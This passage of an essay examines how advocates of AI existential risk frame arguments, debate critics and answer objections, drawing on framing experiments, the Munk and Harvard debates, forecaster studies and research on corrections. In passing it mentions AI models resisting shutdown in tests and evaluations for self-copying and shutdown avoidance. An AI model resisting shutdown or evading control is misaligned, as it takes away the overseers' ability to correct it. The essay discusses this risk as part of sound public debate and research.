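| Expected effect of AI on daily life, such as jobs and health care | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no reduction | +0.21 |
| Wish for scientists to understand the problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |
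| Trust that science solves problems | no clear change | −0.22 |

The article about risks changed readers' attitudes two to three times as much as the article about benefits. But it had the least effect on trust in science and on support for regulation, which is probably what an advocate cares about most. Perhaps most readers already wanted regulation, so their support had little room to grow. Few advocates would welcome the loss of trust in science, since many of them rely on scientists' warnings.

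These numbers may overstate the technique's effect. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skim, so they were comparing attentive readers with a more mixed group. People answered straight after reading, so we don't know whether the effect lasted even a month. Each article also combined several topics, and the experiment can't show which of them changed readers' views. Neither article was mainly about extinction. The two experiments don't establish that everyday harms persuade people and the end of humanity doesn't, because a single sentence and a 400-word article differ in many ways besides their subject.

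The articles also gave readers only one side, which rarely happens in a debate. Chong and Druckman studied competition between frames in "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), with experiments on urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition altered the effects of framing without eliminating them. Because a critic in a debate will present a competing frame, an advocate should expect reframing to have less effect there than the table suggests, and shouldn't expect repetition to make up the difference.

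### Four moves that people call reframing

Advocates use "reframing" for at least four moves, which differ in what part of the new argument would still hold if the critic were right about the old one.

One way to change the frame is to use new words for the same claim. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, a page of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Andrew Critch urges people to say "AI x-risk" ("x" for existential) instead of "long-term AI risk". He suggests "large scale risk" for audiences who don't know the term. All three terms refer to the same danger, and proof that AI could never threaten humanity would refute the claim however it was worded. This is usually the closest the AI debate comes to equivalence framing, but the terms aren't fully equivalent, because "long-term" also suggests that the danger is far off. Someone who expects it within a decade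 has a good reason to drop the phrase.

One way to change the frame is to give a different reason for the same policy. Someone who wants AI regulated because it might escape control can argue for regulation on the ground that data centres use too much energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a favourable or an unfavourable account of AI's environmental impact. The favourable account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So what people hear about the environment can change their view of regulating AI, although it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist shutdown. The environmental case for regulation would survive even if the extinction argument failed. But "regulation" may cover both electricity limits and safety tests, and a company could comply with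 a limit on a data centre's electricity use while training a system that nobody can control.

Changing the frame can mean changing which risk is being discussed. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that the cigarette maker Philip Morris was a better comparison for AI risk than *Terminator*. A company that profits from a harmful product is a real danger, but customers can stop buying cigarettes and a court can fine the manufacturer, whereas the loss-of-control argument is about a system that nobody can stop. Someone who pictures Philip Morris will worry about corporate misconduct, whether or not Piper intended that, and could keep worrying even if a critic proved that machines will always accept correction. Campaigners who switch from extinction to jobs or children's safety also change the risk, but more openly.

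Changing the frame can mean changing the subject. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and to explain how people can design AI transparently so that it reduces bias and serves the public. The institute is a non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems. It based this advice on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). An advocate who followed the advice would stop making the argument about extinction. This isn't a fault in the advice, because the institute isn't trying to win that argument. But the critic's objection would go unanswered, and an audience that had heard it might notice.

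These moves are easy to confuse in practice, because an advocate can set out to make one and end up making another.

### Ruthenis's proposal to talk about software

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Reframing the AI Risk* (2022) that people rejected warnings about AI risk largely because accepting them was embarrassing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), looked like science fiction because of the media. Researchers had also promised it too early, and their successors were wary of doing so again. He granted that some resistance came from people whose careers depended on the technology, but argued that if this were the whole story, the public and the institutions that AI threatened would already have sided with those giving the warnings.

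Ruthenis therefore suggested giving up words such as "intelligence" and "AGI" and looking for a frame that was *robust*, *respectable* and *safety-promoting*. A robust frame would be a true description that survived scrutiny. A respectable frame would give people standing for acting on it, so researchers who were privately worried could rally behind it without harming their careers. Companies that acted on a safety-promoting frame would reduce the danger.

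One way to change the frame is to treat AI models as software. Large programs are often a mess that nobody fully understands, their failures can become more serious as they grow more complex, and they contain security holes unless they are properly audited. AI models have the same faults. Most people would think it mad to put a program that nobody had audited, and nobody could fix, in charge of critical infrastructure. Anyone who agrees has a reason to fund interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a model, even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

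Ruthenis used the disease problem to show the power of framing, and wrote that one can tell many stories from a single set of facts without omitting any. That is true when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths, but it isn't true of the software frame. Entman points out that a frame's omissions may matter as much as its contents, and this one omits the idea that a system might act to prevent people from correcting it, which a software bug doesn't do. Ruthenis tried to reword the loss-of-control claim but described a different risk, that of faulty software failing in use.

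Ruthenis saw part of this difficulty. The frame covers products that companies deploy, but Ruthenis thought the more serious danger came from experiments inside laboratories. To cover those, advocates might borrow language from nuclear power and pollution, and talk of powerful "glitches" that could "spill over" into the world. Once the software argument was respectable, they could move on to cases in which models behave like agents. Persuading people in stages also raises a question of honesty, separate from whether it would work.

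A commenter called the talk of bugs dangerously misleading. A bug is something the programmer didn't intend, so the word implies that we know what we want the program to do and need only write it more carefully. But a model's behaviour comes from training, which developers neither fully understand nor fully control. This objection is serious because it challenges the frame's robustness, which Ruthenis had set as a condition. An advocate can answer much of it by dropping the word "bug" and keeping the claim that nobody can properly audit or repair these programs, which is even truer of a trained model than of ordinary code.

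Another complaint was that framing AI risk as a security problem put it in the wrong field. Computer security already lacks money, governments do little about it, and its practitioners have their own priorities and ways of thinking. AI would become one more small item on their list. This was a real drawback, but security also had professional auditors and established standards that people working on AI risk could have used.

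Another commenter expected machine-learning researchers to see through the new vocabulary. They would hear about "advanced software security", ask a few questions, realise that the speaker meant AGI, and conclude that the "paranoid AGI transhumanists" were now getting sneaky. People who were already sympathetic might just be confused. The commenter mentioned that the journalist Matthew Yglesias had recommended nearly the opposite, embracing *Terminator* because it made the danger concrete for a broad audience. The worry about euphemism applies most to well-known advocates, because if someone famous for predicting extinction gave a talk on software quality, the audience would probably guess that it was about AI risk.

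### What later events overtook

The embarrassment that Ruthenis wanted to avoid has largely gone. By September 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters they saw the danger, and the heads of leading AI companies wanted to pace development. The commenter who worried about euphemism had expected such a change, because DeepMind and OpenAI already used the term "AGI" openly in 2022 and each impressive new model would make it look less like a fantasy. Entman notes that once people widely accept a term, a speaker who uses a different one may seem to lack credibility or may puzzle them. Advocates who still carefully avoid saying "AGI", which could damage their credibility in 2022, may therefore now lose credibility by avoiding it.

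The plan to introduce agent-like behaviour later also became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and another commenter soon noticed people talking to it as they would to a human. It is hard to present AI as a mechanism with no will of its own when the listener talks to it every day or has read that models resisted shutdown in tests.

The argument over who counts as an expert has also reversed. The commenter who predicted the end of the stigma wanted people to defer less to anyone who worked in machine learning, and more to staff at AGI laboratories and others who had studied AGI specifically. In 2026, Prospect complained that the press already deferred in much this way.

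The argument about infrastructure has lasted better, and it may now be more useful with critics than with the public. An advocate could start from the safety engineering that Pinker already recommends. If a power company proposes to install a system, the advocate could ask who has audited it and whether anyone could repair it, without using any terms that Pinker disputes. Pinker might agree at every step and still think extinction preposterous, so the advocate would gain an ally on audits but they would still disagree about catastrophe as much as before.

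## Whether debating critics changes minds

The case for debating critics of AI risk depends on four claims: critics' arguments will reach the audience anyway, unanswered arguments persuade people, direct exchange exposes mistakes on either side, and listeners move towards the better argument. A debate might change the minds of the participants or the audience, and little can be inferred about one group from evidence about the other.

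Well-known critics will find an audience whether or not advocates debate them. Steven Pinker refused to debate Scott Alexander on stage and published his case instead. About a quarter of respondents to Politico's poll already suspected that the warnings of extinction were marketing. But a debate may give an obscure critic the largest audience he has ever had, and Prospect complained in October that the press was ignoring critical voices.

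It is harder to test whether silence helps the critic, because researchers would have to compare people who heard only the critic's argument with people who also heard a reply. There is better evidence that a reply can change the mind of the person it addresses. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that talking to an AI made people believe conspiracy theories less, even when they thought the AI was human. But a reply in such a conversation can address the person's own reasons, whereas people watching a debate hear replies to someone else's. Most conspiracy theories are also about supposed past events, so a reply can cite records, which don't exist for what AI will do by 2100.

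### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The physicist Max Tegmark and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

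Before the Munk debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports an official swing of three points to the critics, which would leave 64% in favour. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a swing of four points. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening and the organisers asked for votes by email, so the people who voted afterwards may not have been those who voted before, which could easily account for a change of this size.

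Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, the difference between the numbers moving each way. If 9% of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost about six points and gained about three, giving the same three-point swing even though 9% of the audience had changed their minds.

The side that starts with more support has more people to lose. Most Americans already see a danger from AI, so an advocate who debates an equally persuasive critic in front of a typical American audience should expect to lose support in the vote.

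We can't tell from the vote whether the better argument persuaded listeners, because there is no independent measure of which argument was better. Some arguments were easier to understand, though. Mitchell said that people had always been afraid of new technology and that researchers in the 1960s had wrongly thought human-level AI was close. Anyone can understand those points without preparation, unlike the argument that machines might resist shutdown.

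### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

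Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They were able to match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

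The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. How far people's estimates moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity, by their own account | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
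|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The pattern among everyone else is clearer and is what we would expect if the arguments were new to some listeners and familiar to others.

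Before the event, people who knew little about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Soares left them better informed if he is right about the danger, but he made their beliefs less accurate if the more experienced listeners' lower estimates were closer to the truth.

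There are several reasons not to generalise from this evening. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and began with a median estimate of about 50%. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for a similar question that didn't ask them to assume that companies went unimpeded. Without a control group, we can't separate the effects of the talk, Kestin's questions and being asked twice. People answered straight after Soares's talk and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

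We can't conclude that advocates do better with a moderator than with opponents, because Harvard and Toronto measured changes of opinion differently. In Toronto the audience could only vote for or against the motion. A listener whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% would have counted as a change at Harvard, but might have voted for the motion both times in Toronto.

### How the debaters in Toronto talked past each other

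A debate could be worth holding for the debaters' sake if each side found the other's mistakes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion, watched the Toronto debate and identified five ways the two sides had talked past each other.

LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares their disagreement to how an outside observer and a fire chief might see the risk of fire spreading through a city. The observer can say it isn't much of a problem in practice, while the chief thinks about it constantly. They agree about how often cities burn, but the observer takes the fire department's work for granted.

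All four debaters and the moderator also drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a meteor that was going to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was most critical of his own side here, because Bengio had come close to conceding that people should worry only if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away.

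The debaters in Toronto also changed the subject to policy. People can think that alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition. Similarly, Byrnes thought the risk from AI was very large but was weakly opposed to a proposed ban on large training runs. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Under that scheme, the debaters responded to causal claims about what AI might do by making moral claims about what governments should do.

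Mitchell argued that talk of extinction was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. This was an objection about priorities, although the motion was about whether the threat exists. Byrnes replies that the objection assumes the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention even if that leaves somewhat less for other serious problems.

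Byrnes also thought both sides made their substantive arguments in a way that conveyed which side the audience should like. He thinks this is a good way to win a debate but not to find the truth.

The format also hid a disagreement between the two critics. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, while Mitchell thought it would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Because they were on the same team, the audience never had to choose between their views.

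An advocate would need different arguments for LeCun and Mitchell. Byrnes would try to convince LeCun that LeCun's design for an obedient human-level AI wouldn't work. If it doesn't, LeCun can't rely on good people's AIs to stop bad people's AIs. With Mitchell, Byrnes would argue that nobody should be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, and that something can be a threat even if no one has a tested mathematical model of it. Either conversation could easily have taken up the whole debate.

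### Two groups of forecasters who tried harder

In an adversarial collaboration, people with competing views are meant to work together towards the truth, and they have more time than in a debate. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after a larger project had failed to produce agreement.

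The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the forecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side.

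Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, divided between AI and a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute designed the second study partly to test this. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They published the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

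The study included 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped to find the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group a median of 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change them. The sceptics also did extra reading and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

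The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which humanity had fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than what many advocates fear, because it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but lets a reasonable number of people live.

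The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

Even that movement mostly had causes other than argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the definition did not cover. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more ended higher only because of a typing mistake in the original forecast.

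The two sides seem to have mostly understood each other's arguments. In a survey afterwards, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned group could explain that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong. The sceptics could explain that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, is technically difficult, and that competition makes companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call the survey "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement in one chapter and "strong" evidence in their conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate with 22 participants.

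### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate for 2100. Most would have an answer by 2030. The researchers collected forecasts on the 33 most promising to find out how much each answer would change people's estimates on average, allowing for how likely that answer was.

In the paper's example, a concerned participant thinks catastrophe is 25% likely and some reassuring event is 20% likely. If the event happens, her estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, or 25%. It has to equal her current estimate, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now.

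The same rule limits the sceptics much more. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So she may be quite willing to change her mind and still be right, given her own estimate, to expect that she won't have to.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their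 estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if 2030 arrived without such a finding.

The sceptics in this study distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would move them, so test results are likely to persuade them more than another explanation of why machines might seek power. Many kinds of AI progress, and AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

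However, people don't always correctly predict what would change their minds. The concerned participants mostly predicted that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of new political attention. After ten minutes considering whether AI would kill growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, they treated such events as a serious warning sign. But after about an hour, the median participant concluded that the events would make catastrophe less likely, perhaps because they would provoke a response.

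The longer-term forecasts explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

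The two groups reasoned differently about these forecasts. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. By multiplying the probabilities on its own list, the first group could get a small chance of extinction and the second a small chance of survival. Neither could show from the multiplication alone which list was the right starting point.

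### What the lack of agreement shows

After talking for eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed by a factor of 170. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities and their rationality and current beliefs are common knowledge among them. The theorem doesn't imply that either group was being unreasonable, because they had different starting points.

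Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of the earlier tournament. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no one can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future.

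A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the second study drew a harsher conclusion. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so if this one can't move clever people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't good enough. Another commenter pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favours the other side by default. That explains why advocates argue as they do, but as the first commenter replied, it doesn't make such arguments more reliable.

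The superforecasters' record on AI weakens the case for deferring to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's forecasts that had come due by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But on AI, according to the Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

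Both groups therefore expected slower progress than occurred, and the sceptics' error was larger. This matters more for the dispute about timing, where their forecasts were four centuries apart, than for whether a powerful AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. A sceptic could accept a much earlier date without changing his mind about either of those questions.

### Debate as a check on error

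In his interview for Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he saw no evidence that the participants would have agreed even after a thousand hours on the project. Perhaps agreement is the wrong goal, since a debate can also help each side learn where its argument is weakest and what evidence would bear on it.

By that standard the collaboration did fairly well. It showed that most of these sceptics expected very powerful AI this century and thought serious harm quite likely in the long run, and that many found their own estimates worryingly high. Without it, advocates might have assumed that the sceptics were confident AI would be safe, or wasted time explaining to them that AI would become powerful. The study also produced predictions that people can check in 2030, which a stage debate is unlikely to do.

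But participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each on the work, or between 550 and 2,200 hours in total, and the researchers chose people who were good at explaining themselves and willing to cooperate. Moderators still had to step in a few times when the discussion became combative. An advocate in a ninety-minute public debate can't expect the same benefits, and Pinker's objections to stage debates apply much more to such debates than to this kind of exchange.

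Some people who work on AI risk go further and argue that their field should not try to educate its critics yet. They think an educational campaign makes sense when experts broadly agree, as they do about climate change or asteroid impacts, where mathematical models have been accurate. AI risk is a young field without such models or agreement, so they think it would gain more from engaging constructively with sceptics.

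In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16.2% but the median was 5%, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. Experts this divided can't give the public a single answer. Advocates can reasonably teach people the main arguments, what tests have found and how far researchers disagree, since none of that requires a consensus about the risk. The Harvard newcomers needed that sort of introduction, and it would have helped them to hear why some well-informed people gave much lower estimates than Soares.

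Engagement also has to include critics who might be right about something. The superforecasters knew less about AI than the people they were arguing with and underestimated its progress, but they had spent years learning how often confident predictions fail. Advocates seldom get criticism informed by that experience from one another. They don't need a public debate to get it, and they may well listen better in private.

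## Whether to repeat an objection in order to answer it

An advocate who answers a critic in public usually has to repeat what the critic said. For example, explaining why a machine with no desire for power might still resist shutdown means mentioning the idea that only a power-hungry machine would. Some listeners will never have heard that objection before, and they might remember it but forget the answer.

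### How research on backfire has fared

People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Denying a claim usually requires repeating it, which makes it more familiar, and a week later a listener may remember the claim but not the denial. The denial would have backfired if people who heard it ended up believing the claim more than people who heard nothing.

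*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) identifies only one clear demonstration that repeating a myth to correct it can lead people to believe it, an unpublished study of a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and thought worse of the vaccine than people who had not seen it. Experts later advised teachers and journalists to repeat false claims as little as possible.

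Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. One team used the same flyer, tested people a week later, and found that it reduced misconceptions more than a version giving only the facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports another failure to replicate backfire with vaccine myths. Ecker and colleagues tested the case where backfire seemed most likely, when people first hear a false claim from its correction. In three experiments with 1,718 people, they showed some participants obscure claims with a "false" label and no explanation. Up to a week later, these participants were no more inclined to believe the claims than people who had never seen them.

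Researchers also feared that corrections would harden people's views by threatening their political beliefs. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) traces this idea to Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who found that some corrections strengthened misperceptions that suited the reader's ideology. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that this backfire effect is uncommon, though some risk remains when a speaker repeats a claim without clearly marking it as false.

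Raising an objection in order to deny it may be riskier when listeners distrust the speaker. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave people news reports containing an unprompted denial. In one, a football club's chairman says that a player has not been dropped for failing a drug test. Readers who had heard nothing about drugs did not become more likely to suspect drug use, either immediately or a week later. But when the researchers chose reports that would make readers doubt the denial, they found mixed evidence that it backfired. This could matter for AI, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. An executive who begins by denying that his warnings are marketing may give some listeners the idea, though the risk is lower for an academic with nothing to sell.

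### The AI Impacts survey

The most direct evidence about AI risk is small and dates from 2024, before the burst of news that preceded the autumn 2026 polls. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

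At first, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument and left them unanswered. Among people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 15% lowered their estimate, 20% raised it and 65% didn't change it. The mean estimate in that round rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

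A sign test helps show which result could be noise. It ignores the people who didn't move and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. In 28 tosses, a split of 21 to 7 or worse, in either direction, happens about 1.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation of the fall. In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 people are 100 and 75, and 175 tosses split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. The published percentages are rounded, so the true counts could range from 98 against 77, which chance would match about 13% of the time, to 102 against 73, which it would match about 3% of the time. The rise might be real, but it could easily be noise.

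An advocate will care more about the difference between the rounds. Of the people who changed their answers, 75% lowered them when they saw counterarguments, compared with 43% when they didn't. A gap that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. However, AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to the rounds, so the rounds may also have differed in other ways.

Adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the change, which one reader of the results called embarrassing for humans. But people who learn new reasons to doubt a claim should lower their estimate of its probability, unless the reasons are bad. We can't tell from the survey whether these people were misled or better informed.

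Some other results cast doubt on how much the answers meant. One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. It ranked third from bottom for raising people's estimates but third from top for how compelling people found it. Perhaps people were rating how well it supported its claim about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

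The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. But 500 people divided among eleven arguments is about 45 each, of whom perhaps nine would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so the ranking could change if a couple of people had answered differently.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates use it so often. A reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. More than half the participants had started above that, so they were in effect being told that experts were less worried than they were. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to experts more worried than themselves.

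AI Impacts tested arguments alone and arguments with unanswered objections. It did not test objections followed by replies, which an advocate would normally offer and a reader suggested trying.

### Objections with an answer and without one

Researchers have tested this combination many times on other subjects. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled 42 studies comparing messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments with messages that ignored them, and 65 studies of messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that refuting the objections was more persuasive than ignoring them (a correlation of 0.08), and that mentioning them without refuting them was less persuasive (a correlation of −0.05).

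These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who heard the objections refuted were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who heard no objections. For those who heard objections that went unanswered, the figure would be 47.5%, compared with 52.5% of those who heard none. The ordering of these three approaches seems fairly reliable, since *Testing a model of message sidedness* found it again across 17 messages. But a later review of 1,149 studies, covering 30 choices of this kind, found that the option that does better on average often does worse in a particular case.

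The AI Impacts result fits this pattern, though the fall there was much steeper than a correlation of 0.05 would suggest. The lesson for advocates is to avoid raising an objection without answering it. Saying "of course, some people think machines will never want power" may sound fair-minded, but it gives listeners a reason to doubt the argument without a rebuttal.

### Replying with facts, exposing a technique, or staying silent

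In 2019 Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, published six online experiments testing whether leaving a critic unanswered helps the critic. Five were about vaccination and one was about climate change, with 1,773 participants in total. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science. An advocate for the science then said nothing, gave the facts (a "topic" rebuttal), exposed the denier's way of arguing (a "technique" rebuttal), or gave both rebuttals.

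In the vaccination experiments, for example, the denier said that nobody should have to take a vaccine until it was 100% safe. A responder using a topic rebuttal described the vaccine's safety record, while one using a technique rebuttal said that expecting 100% safety was impossible, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100% safe.

People who heard a reply had attitudes about half a standard deviation more favourable to the science than people who heard none. Replies about the facts and replies about technique worked about equally well, improving attitudes and intentions by between 0.2 and 0.35 of a standard deviation, and Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that using both was better than using one. They also found no backfire effect, even among American conservatives and people who distrusted vaccines, who seemed to benefit most from the replies.

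The replies usually reduced the damage but did not undo it. In five of the six experiments, the discussion left people less favourable to the science overall, even though many had heard an advocate. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise advocates to turn up unless their refusal would cancel the event. They questioned people straight after the discussion, so the benefit of the replies may have faded later.

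An advocate for AI safety could easily copy the topic rebuttals, but should be wary of copying the technique rebuttals. Schmid and Betsch list five techniques of denial: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence and false logic. It would be absurd to call Yann LeCun a fake expert on AI. The charge of impossible expectations could also be made against the advocate, because someone who says companies must prove a system safe before releasing it is demanding nearly what the vaccine denier demanded. That demand is unreasonable for a vaccine because people have measured the risk and found it tiny. Whether it is unreasonable for a very capable AI depends on how large the risk is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

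### Warning people in advance

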